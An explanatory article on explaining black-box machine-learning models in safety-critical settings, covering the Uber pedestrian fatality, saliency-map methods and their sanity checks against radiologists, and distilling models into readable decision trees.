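# Explaining black-box machine-learning models in safety-critical systems

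## What is a black-box model, and what counts as an explanation of one?

A machine-learning model is software that gets its behaviour from example data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. It is a black box if a person cannot follow how it turns an input into an output. Such models help doctors diagnose disease, judges decide on bail and parole, and cars avoid accidents. The people responsible for the results often want to know why a model gave a particular output. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research into how to explain these outputs.

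### Too complex, or kept secret

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two meanings of "black box". Some models are too complicated for any human to comprehend. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple numerical units, tend to be of this kind. Other models are black boxes because a company owns them and withholds the details. A secret model may be quite simple, as the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Stop Explaining Black Box Models and Use Interpretable Models Instead* points out.

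Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts widely use to estimate the chance that someone will be arrested again after release. The score uses more than 130 factors but not the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know about the omission.

The owner of a secret model can open it by publishing it, but publishing the millions of numbers inside a deep network barely helps the reader understand it. Some explanation methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on both kinds of black box, provided the owner lets somebody run the model.

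Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* calls a system safety-critical if its failure could kill people, seriously damage property or harm the environment, and lists medical devices, flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. IEEE's topic page *Safety Critical* ties the label to special requirements for how engineers develop and verify a system and what evidence of reliability they produce before it goes into operation. The label depends on how a model is used, so the same image classifier can be safety-critical when it looks for pedestrians but not when it sorts holiday photographs. Much of the literature on explanation comes from courts and lending, which are high-stakes but safety-critical only in a looser sense, so applying its findings to industrial plants and vehicles requires some care.

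### One decision, from sensor to investigation

On 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running a "proprietary developmental automated driving system" built by Uber, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The published record is detailed enough to trace the system's decision step by step.

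The car combined data from radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance by laser. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the radar detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, and the lidar detected her soon after.

For about five seconds, the software then alternated between classifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It used each label to predict the object's path, and a vehicle or a bicycle would presumably be travelling in the next lane in the same direction as the car. The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian because it could assign that label only near a crosswalk, and she was not near one.

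The threshold is the point at which an output triggers an action. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that the SUV's system identified a bicycle moving into its path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely. The system alerted the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, according to the transport news site Streetsblog (2019).

The operator had been looking at her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began steering left 0.02 seconds before it, when the car's log recorded a speed of 39 mph. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It also found that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

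Nearly all XAI methods explain the model, which is only one link in this chain. A perfect account of why the classifier chose "bicycle" would have left out the phone and the one-second gap before the alert. Sometimes the model is the wrong link to explain. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator to full speed (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

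### The alarm model

A small invented example makes the vocabulary of the field easier to pin down. A plant has an alarm that receives three yes-or-no signs: a (high pressure), b (high temperature) and c (valve open). Each is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is not. The alarm model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.3ab

and the alarm sounds when the score is 0.5 or above. The last term adds 0.3 only when pressure and temperature are both high. The valve sign c reaches the model but does not appear in the formula. The case to explain is the one in which all three signs are present, a = b = c = 1. The score is then 0.9 and the alarm sounds.

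Anyone can read this model's formula, so it is not a black box. This makes it useful for testing explanation methods, because we can check their output against the formula.

### What counts as an explanation

Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, a field guide for newcomers, use a broad working description of explanation rather than a philosophical definition. They count any information that helps a user understand and communicate why a model shows some pattern of decisions and how individual decisions come about. Rudin adds a useful restriction, that an explanation should be about how the model works rather than how the world works. By that standard, "High pressure raised the score by this much" explains an alarm model, but "High pressure bursts pipes" does not, even if it is true.

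A *local* explanation accounts for one decision, such as the alarm at a = b = c = 1. A *global* explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole, here across all eight combinations of signs. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. An *intrinsically interpretable* model needs no such method because a person can read its structure.

Two more terms describe the quality of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how well it reflects what the model computes, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. Confusing the two causes serious problems because a convincing explanation can misdescribe the model. For example, many plant engineers would accept "The alarm sounded because the pressure was high and the valve was open," even if the model had used only the pressure reading.

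Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, most of which depend explicitly on age and criminal history but not on race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race, a second model that imitates the first could produce the rule that a person will be arrested because he is black. The rule might reproduce the first model's predictions quite accurately, even though the first model doesn't calculate them that way. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of factors) that depended on race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot check because the formula is secret.

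Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes it to be the model's real reasoning. An implausible explanation at least makes the reader suspicious. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text.)

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, and that researchers can assess it by asking users. Asking users does not work for faithfulness, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model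 is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

So researchers test faithfulness indirectly. One common test deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes. Each test depends on its own assumptions, and results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of the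 input space. That seems the right question for engineering, where people accept inexact gauges but want to know how large the error is.

An explanation has *stability* if it changes little when the input changes slightly or the method is rerun with a different random seed. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the demand for stability to the assumption that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning was similar, so the explanations should be similar too. Instability is therefore a warning sign that an explanation may not reflect the model's reasoning. Stability is much weaker evidence that it does, since a method that returned the same heat map for every input would be perfectly stable.

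### Three families of methods

Ras and colleagues sort the methods for deep networks into visualisation, distillation and intrinsic methods.

*Visualisation* highlights the parts of an input that strongly influence the output. It is based on a *feature attribution*, a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed. A *saliency map* shows these scores as a heat map over the input, such as an image. Some methods trace signals backwards through the network from output to input, and others alter the input and measure how the output changes. If a network labels a photograph "bedroom" and the pixels of the bed score highly, the label was probably sensitive to the bed.

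*Distillation* trains a simple model, the *surrogate*, to imitate the black box, and people then read the surrogate. The surrogate might be a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. It can cover the model's whole behaviour or only inputs close to one case. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the black box give the same output. It is a weaker property than faithfulness; the race rule above, for example, could have high fidelity without being faithful. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in the preprint of the same guide, suggest treating a surrogate's explanation as a hypothesis about why the network chose a label, which is about the right amount of trust to place in it.

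The boundary between these two families is not sharp. Ras and colleagues classify LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining single decisions, as distillation because both fit a simple model. But the user often sees a score for each feature, much as in visualisation.

Visualisation and distillation are both post-hoc. With *intrinsic methods*, by contrast, the designer builds the explanation into the model, and training produces the two together. Ras and colleagues use the term for deep networks that give an explanation along with their output, for instance by comparing parts of an image with typical examples learned in training. The wider class of intrinsically interpretable models also includes much simpler ones. In a statement to the US Senate, Rudin describes 2HELPS2B, a score for seizure risk in critically ill patients. Neurologists read certain factors from measurements of the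 patient's brain, add up the points and look up the risk in a table. Rudin wants such models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verifying. Their example is attention, the weights by which a network concentrates on some parts of its input. Researchers long took these weights for a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

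### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Different people need different explanations. The most systematic attempt to set out who needs what is IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard in draft, before IEEE published it. The standard sets levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

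Developers are not among those groups, because the standard requires them to supply the transparency. They still need technical explanations. For example, Ras and colleagues mention checking whether a model relies on reasonable areas of an image, and revising it if it does not.

An operator needs a simple explanation in time to act on it. The draft standard proposes a user manual at level 1, a "why did you just do that?" function at level 3 and a "what would you do if...?" function at level 4. Such functions suit a care robot in a quiet room but are useless two tenths of a second before a collision. Ras and colleagues found few methods designed for decisions under time pressure.

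The affected person may be a patient, a defendant or a pedestrian. For bystanders, the draft first requires only that a machine identify itself as a machine, and then adds information about the data it collects. A defendant also needs grounds for challenging the outcome, though what the law guarantees here is a separate question.

Auditors and certifiers care more about the system than about any one decision, and they need information that a heat map does not provide. At the lower levels, they need a technical specification and evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system. At the higher levels, they may also need source code, everything required to repeat the tests, and the composition and origin of the training data.

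Aircraft carry a flight recorder, confusingly also called a "black box", so that accident investigators can trace what happened. The simple recorders in driverless cars showed only what went wrong, not why, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. For robots, the draft standard starts with a recording of the surroundings (level 1) and a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements (level 2). It then adds the high-level decisions (level 3), the reasons for them (level 4) and tools for viewing the log (level 5).

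A black-box model causes trouble at Level 4 because it contains no readable reason that a logger could copy. A separate method has to generate one, so the log then contains an interpretation alongside the measurements. The standard's drafters disagreed about whether this was desirable at all, since a system's own interpretation of events could introduce bias or error into the record.

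## How do heat maps show what a model responded to?

The scores behind a saliency map come from either tracing the output backwards through the network or changing part of the image and running the network again. Only the first method requires access to the network's internal numbers.

### Tracing the output backwards

The simplest map shows the gradient. If S is the network's score for a class such as "pneumonia" and xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, that pixel's attribution is

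Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

One kind of heat map shows, for each pixel, how fast the model's score would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Training software already calculates derivatives of this kind, so one backward pass through the network gives the values for every pixel.

A gradient shows only how the output responds to very small changes in the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. A risk score that has reached its maximum behaves the same way, and those are often the scores people most want to understand.

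Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to a late layer of the network. Their method is for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. Each filter k produces a feature map Aᵏ, a grid that records where its pattern appears. In the last convolutional layers the patterns tend to be parts of objects, and the grid still shows roughly where they are. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the class score yᶜ over the Z cells of the grid:

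αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Negative cells probably belong to other classes, and maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the target object. Working so late in the network also lowers the map's resolution. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells. Such a map can locate a cat but can't show whether its stripes led the network to choose "tiger cat". Their Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU on the way back.

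If a network ends by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages, the values in its Grad-CAM map before the final ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map only rearranges evidence already in the score. It can show where in the image a wrong score came from, but it provides no independent evidence of whether the score is wrong.

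Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, sends back the score itself instead of its derivative. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole amount reaches the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can compute the same function and still get different LRP scores. Their example is a pair of tiny networks:

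f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two agree on every input, but LRP divides the credit differently at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. How much this matters depends on the user. A developer may care about how the output is computed, but an operator would be puzzled if two alarms that always behaved identically came with different explanations.

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, deals with both the flat regions and the dependence on internal wiring. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, collects the gradient at each point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

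IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions always add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Completeness makes this approximation easy to check, because if the attributions don't add up to the change in output, the program needs more steps.

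The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. Such proofs establish that no other method in a given class has certain properties, but not whether a radiologist or plant engineer needs those properties.

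Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### Changing the input and watching the output

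Occlusion covers one patch of the image, often with a grey square, runs the network again, and repeats this for each patch. If the score for "dog" falls sharply when the square covers the dog's head, the head gets a high attribution. The method is easy to explain to a non-specialist, and it measures the model's behaviour directly, by recording how much the score changes when each patch is covered.

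Occlusion is slow because it needs a full run of the network for every patch. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, which Selvaraju and colleagues estimate takes roughly a tenth of the computation or less. Repeated steps also slow integrated gradients, which *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* lists among the methods that take substantially longer than single-pass ones.

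Covering one patch at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two lesions is enough for a diagnosis, hiding one barely changes the score, and both look unimportant. Learned masks get round this by searching over whole regions. Ras and colleagues list Fong and Vedaldi's "meaningful perturbation" of 2017 as a foundational example. The program adjusts a mask over the image, usually by trial steps along the gradient, to minimise

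score of the masked image + λ × area removed

where λ sets the price of removing more. The result is a small region whose removal does the most damage to the score. A program has to solve this optimisation afresh for each image, and the answer depends on λ and on what fills the hole.

### Three methods on the alarm model

These methods give different results on the alarm model, score = 0.1 + 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.3ab, when all three signs are present. We have to let a and b vary continuously between 0 and 1 to take gradients.

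The gradient for a is 0.3 + 0.3b, which is 0.6 when b = 1. The gradient for b is 0.2 + 0.3a, or 0.5 when a = 1. Occlusion gives the same numbers, because setting a to zero lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, and setting b to zero lowers it to 0.4. (The two methods coincide here only because the score is a straight-line function of each sign when the other stays fixed.)

For integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, both signs rise together, so a = b = α along the path. The gradient for a is then 0.3 + 0.3α, which averages 0.45 from α = 0 to α = 1. The average for b is 0.35.

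| Method | a (pressure) | b (temperature) | c (valve) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.8 |

The score rose by only 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, but the attributions from each of the first two methods add up to 0.3 more than that. The surplus comes from the interaction term, 0.3ab. Removing either the temperature sign or the pressure sign while the other is present removes the whole 0.3. Each figure is therefore correct as the effect of removing one sign alone, but adding them counts the interaction twice. Integrated gradients counts it once, by dividing the 0.3 equally between the two signs.

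Although integrated gradients give a tidier sum, they can hide how features interact. A different model, 0.1 + 0.45a + 0.35b, would have the same integrated gradients, but at high pressure alone it scores 0.55 and triggers the alarm. The real model scores 0.4 in that case and does not trigger it. The attributions therefore don't show whether an alarm needs both signs or only high pressure. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

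A learned mask would give a third kind of answer. If the penalty for removing each sign is between 0.2 and 0.6, the optimal mask removes only pressure. The explanation then leaves out temperature, although removing it would also have silenced the alarm.

### What stands for "absent"?

All the figures in the table depend on the baseline. Suppose the plant normally runs at high pressure, so that the sensible baseline is a = 1, b = 0, where the score is 0.4. Integrated gradients then assigns the whole rise of 0.5 to temperature and nothing to pressure. Neither baseline is wrong, but an operator who isn't told which one the software uses can't interpret the figures.

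The same problem is harder to notice with images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal of its own, and they usually choose black. An image of random noise would also qualify, though black can give cleaner-looking edges. But the formula multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, however much the network relied on it. This is a problem in chest X-rays, where air is dark and a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, appears partly as a dark area in the wrong place. Occlusion requires a similar choice of colour for the square, with the added risk that a network that has never seen a grey square reacts to the square itself.

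### Adapting heat maps to transformers

Most of these methods date from the years when convolutional networks dominated image recognition. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across them through attention. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion work on transformers without changes, since they need only derivatives or repeated runs. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for its feature maps. For this, Chapagai and colleagues used the lists of numbers that represent the 400 patches as they enter the last attention layer, weighted by their summed gradients.

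The substitute worked poorly. Depending on the hospital, between 21% and 51% of the transformer's maps for reported findings on chest X-rays were less concentrated on the chest than a map that coloured the whole image evenly. For a convolutional network, the share was under 3%.

Maps made from attention weights may locate disease better than Grad-CAM maps. The overview *xAI-CV* (2025) cites a study in which attention maps matched the abnormal area of a pneumothorax more closely than Grad-CAM, and physicians rated them higher. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* also favours its transformer's attention maps. In its comparison, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network that read 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. However, there are doubts about attention weights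 as explanations, so even a map that highlights the diseased area may not show what the model responded to.

### Sanity checks

People once judged heat maps mainly by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this can be badly misleading. They reasoned that if a map explains a trained network, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned.

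In their main test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. They randomised one network, the standard image classifier Inception v3, in 17 stages. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new ones. This network's maps should also differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

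Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a model. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its scores scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several stages of randomisation.

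If a model just adds up weighted pixels, its gradient map consists of the weights alone, so random weights produce white noise. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies the weights by the image, so its map still looks like the image even when the weights are random.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) complicated the earlier findings by repeating the weight test on chest X-rays with an explicit pass mark. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation differed more than its maps for two randomly chosen patients.

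| Method | Photographs and small images (2018) | Pneumothorax X-rays (2020) | Pneumonia X-rays (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | fail | pass |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | pass | pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass |

On the pneumothorax images, the results for the gradient and guided backpropagation were reversed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a reason, which is that the result depends on the data as well as the method. It placed two objects in each image and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and so passed the sanity check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which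 leave the gradient unmodified respond when the weights are randomised, but that some of its measurements depended on how this was done.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the test for randomizing the model from the top layer down. While only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still respond to the same edges and textures, so the new maps should still somewhat resemble the originals. The test is also flawed because a method that returned fresh noise every time would pass.

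Failing the test on suitable data is therefore still a good reason for suspicion, but passing it proves little. The test is still used on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer that produces patch-level maps and reports that the maps changed greatly.

### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

Chest X-rays allow another kind of test, because radiologists can outline the disease and researchers can measure how well the heat map matches the outline. Arun and colleagues scored eight methods from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to maps that covered the outlined area and little outside it. For pneumothorax, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.224 and the worst scored 0.024. A network trained specifically to outline the disease scored 0.404.

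A comparison with a fixed template, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, was more telling. The template uses no information about the patient, yet it scored 0.142, and only XRAI beat it by a statistically significant margin. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.519 and the template 0.465, both again ahead of the other seven methods. XRAI agreed best with the radiologists but failed the weight test on both datasets.

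*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten conditions, and a separate group marked the same images to show how well radiologists agree with each other. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29.4% less often. It did worst on small, scattered or oddly shaped findings. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% worse. It did better than the radiologists on two conditions, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

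A poor score may mean either that the network relied on something else in the picture or that the map doesn't accurately show what it relied on. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell which. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network can learn to treat the tube as a sign of pneumothorax, and a faithful map would then highlight the tube and score lower. These studies measure agreement with radiologists, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. They show that a clinician shouldn't use a heat map to find the disease, and Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it instead.

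Newer studies mostly support these findings. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), one radiologist rated explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3. Most scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviews 14 studies and cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 for placing its brightest point on the lesion. Only two of the 14 studies tested their explanations on data from another source.

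Chapagai and colleagues tested heat maps on a large scale in November 2026. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. Both networks' maps had passed the weight test, but on the Stanford images with a human benchmark, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the finding only 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

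The study also tested whether a map can warn that a particular finding is wrong. The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, then checked whether correct findings scored higher than false ones. On their scale, 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, the map got 0.484 at the training hospital, while the model's own confidence got 0.646. In Hanoi the map did better, at 0.618, but was still below confidence, at 0.685.

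Combining the two did not help either. At the training hospital, predictions whose maps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong, after accounting for confidence. In Hanoi the relation was reversed, so an error detector tuned before the move performed worse with the map than without it. This measure is crude, and disagreement between several explanation methods might work better. But the reason for the failure probably applies more widely. A confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, and the map highlights it just as it would highlight actual disease.

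## How is a black box distilled into a simpler model that can be read?

A distilled surrogate, usually a decision tree or a short set of rules, can cover every input at once. A heat map covers only one, so learning how a model behaves in general would mean looking through thousands of heat maps. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) gives the usual justification that people can interpret the surrogate in place of the black box if the two are similar enough.

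The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of inputs, either from records or from a program that generates them.
2. Run the black box on each input and record its output.
3. Train a small tree or rule set to predict those outputs. The correct answers play no part.
4. Run both models on new inputs and count how often they agree. That share is the fidelity.

### Fidelity depends on the inputs

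The rule "alarm if pressure and temperature are both high" matches the alarm model's decision in all eight combinations of signs.

The shorter rule "alarm if a" is always wrong when pressure is high and temperature is not, and right otherwise. If that situation makes up 2% of the logged cases, the rule has a fidelity of 98%. The same rule scores 75% if all eight combinations count equally, and 100% on a log in which pressure was never high without temperature also being high. So a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used to calculate it.

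Fidelity is especially misleading when events are rare. If the alarm sounds in 1% of logged cases, the rule "never alarm" has a fidelity of 99%. One remedy is the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted alarms that are real with the share of real alarms that the rule predicts, and is zero for "never alarm".

A rule can match every decision a black box makes and still leave out how close the score came to the threshold. "Alarm if a and b" doesn't show that high pressure alone brings the score to 0.4, just short of the 0.5 threshold. If the plant lowered the threshold to 0.35, the black box would also sound the alarm on pressure alone, but not on temperature alone, which scores 0.3. The exact rule would then be "alarm if a".

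### Generating inputs where the tree needs them

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data because every split divides the examples, leaving very few for learning the lower branches. A black box removes this limit because it can label as many new inputs as the program generates.

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this advantage in an algorithm called TREPAN. To choose a split deep in the tree, TREPAN generates inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point and runs the network on them. In their experiments it considered at least 1,000 examples before each split. It first expands the branch with the largest value of

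reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. This picks out branches where many inputs arrive and the tree still often disagrees with the network. The experiments limited each tree to 15 splits.

Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% on four data sets. For recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the data. Fidelity was lowest for recognising promoters, another kind of DNA region. There the tree matched the correct answer more often (87.6%) than it matched the network it was meant to describe (85.7%).

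TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, which can produce unrealistic inputs. In a plant where pressure and temperature nearly always rise together, it would generate many cases where only one is high. That would help with the alarm model, because those cases include the one where the rule "alarm if a" fails. But with hundreds of features, the tree may use its few splits on combinations that never occur.

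In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fit a statistical model to the training data and drew new inputs from it for each branch of their tree. The statistical model keeps some of the links between features. Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, another standard program, in all 12 comparisons. Some margins were tiny (F1 scores of 0.970 against 0.967 on a skin-disease task) and others were substantial (0.900 against 0.818 on prostate cancer).

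### What a tree can reveal

Bastani and colleagues also extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from medical records. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on each prediction. One branch of the extracted tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection.

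A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but guessed that such patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them about their risk. The researchers confirmed that the pattern appeared in both the data and the forest. A hospital that used the forest to assign preventive care could have withdrawn that care from people who needed it. A single list of feature scores for the whole forest did not reveal the problem, because the effect appears only within this group of patients. However, the forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24.

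The researchers recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to test whether people could read such trees. One question was about which parts of the surrogate applied to a given group of patients. With the tree, 91% answered correctly, compared with 65% with a rule list (a chain of if-then-else statements). Nurses or plant operators without that background might do worse.

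Repeating the extraction can give a different tree. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest, on average only 67% of corresponding nodes were identical between two trees, even with 20,000 samples. The figure was 25% for an older method. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) lists this variation as a drawback of global surrogates. Trees with different splits can still give nearly the same outputs, so an auditor may mistake a split that arose by chance from the sampling for the black box's own logic.

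### Auditing a model that outsiders cannot run

The owner of a secret model may not let anyone query it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit method that uses only a record of past cases, with the model's scores and the actual outcomes. The method trains one readable model, the mimic, to predict the score and another to predict the outcome. Both are sums of separate curves, one per feature, with optional terms for pairs of features, so an auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the black box seems to assign more risk than the outcomes justify.

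The researchers tested the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One score estimated the chance that someone stopped by New York police had a weapon by adding 3, 1 and 1 points for three signs. The mimic model recovered those numbers and assigned zero points to every other feature. For a Chicago Police score, they supplied 16 features, and the mimic gave no importance to the eight that the police say are not used.

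Distillation worked less well on COMPAS, a rearrest risk score whose workings are secret. No mimic, not even a random forest, got its typical error clearly below 2 points on a ten-point scale, and adding 3,000 cases barely helped. The mimic and the outcome model tended to make larger errors on the same people, which suggests that both lacked some useful information. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's data probably omit features that COMPAS uses.

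The mimic model of COMPAS assigned African Americans more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcomes warranted. But Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis also applies here. If the mimic lacks important features, race may be a proxy for them, so this difference doesn't establish that COMPAS uses race.

### Replacing the black box

Engineers can also replace the black box with the surrogate, rather than using the surrogate only to describe it. The surrogate's fidelity to the black box then no longer matters, because the surrogate makes the decisions. If the rule "alarm if a" controls the alarm, "the pressure was high" is a completely faithful explanation of every alarm. The rule may be a bad one, but engineers can see exactly what it does and test it against the plant.

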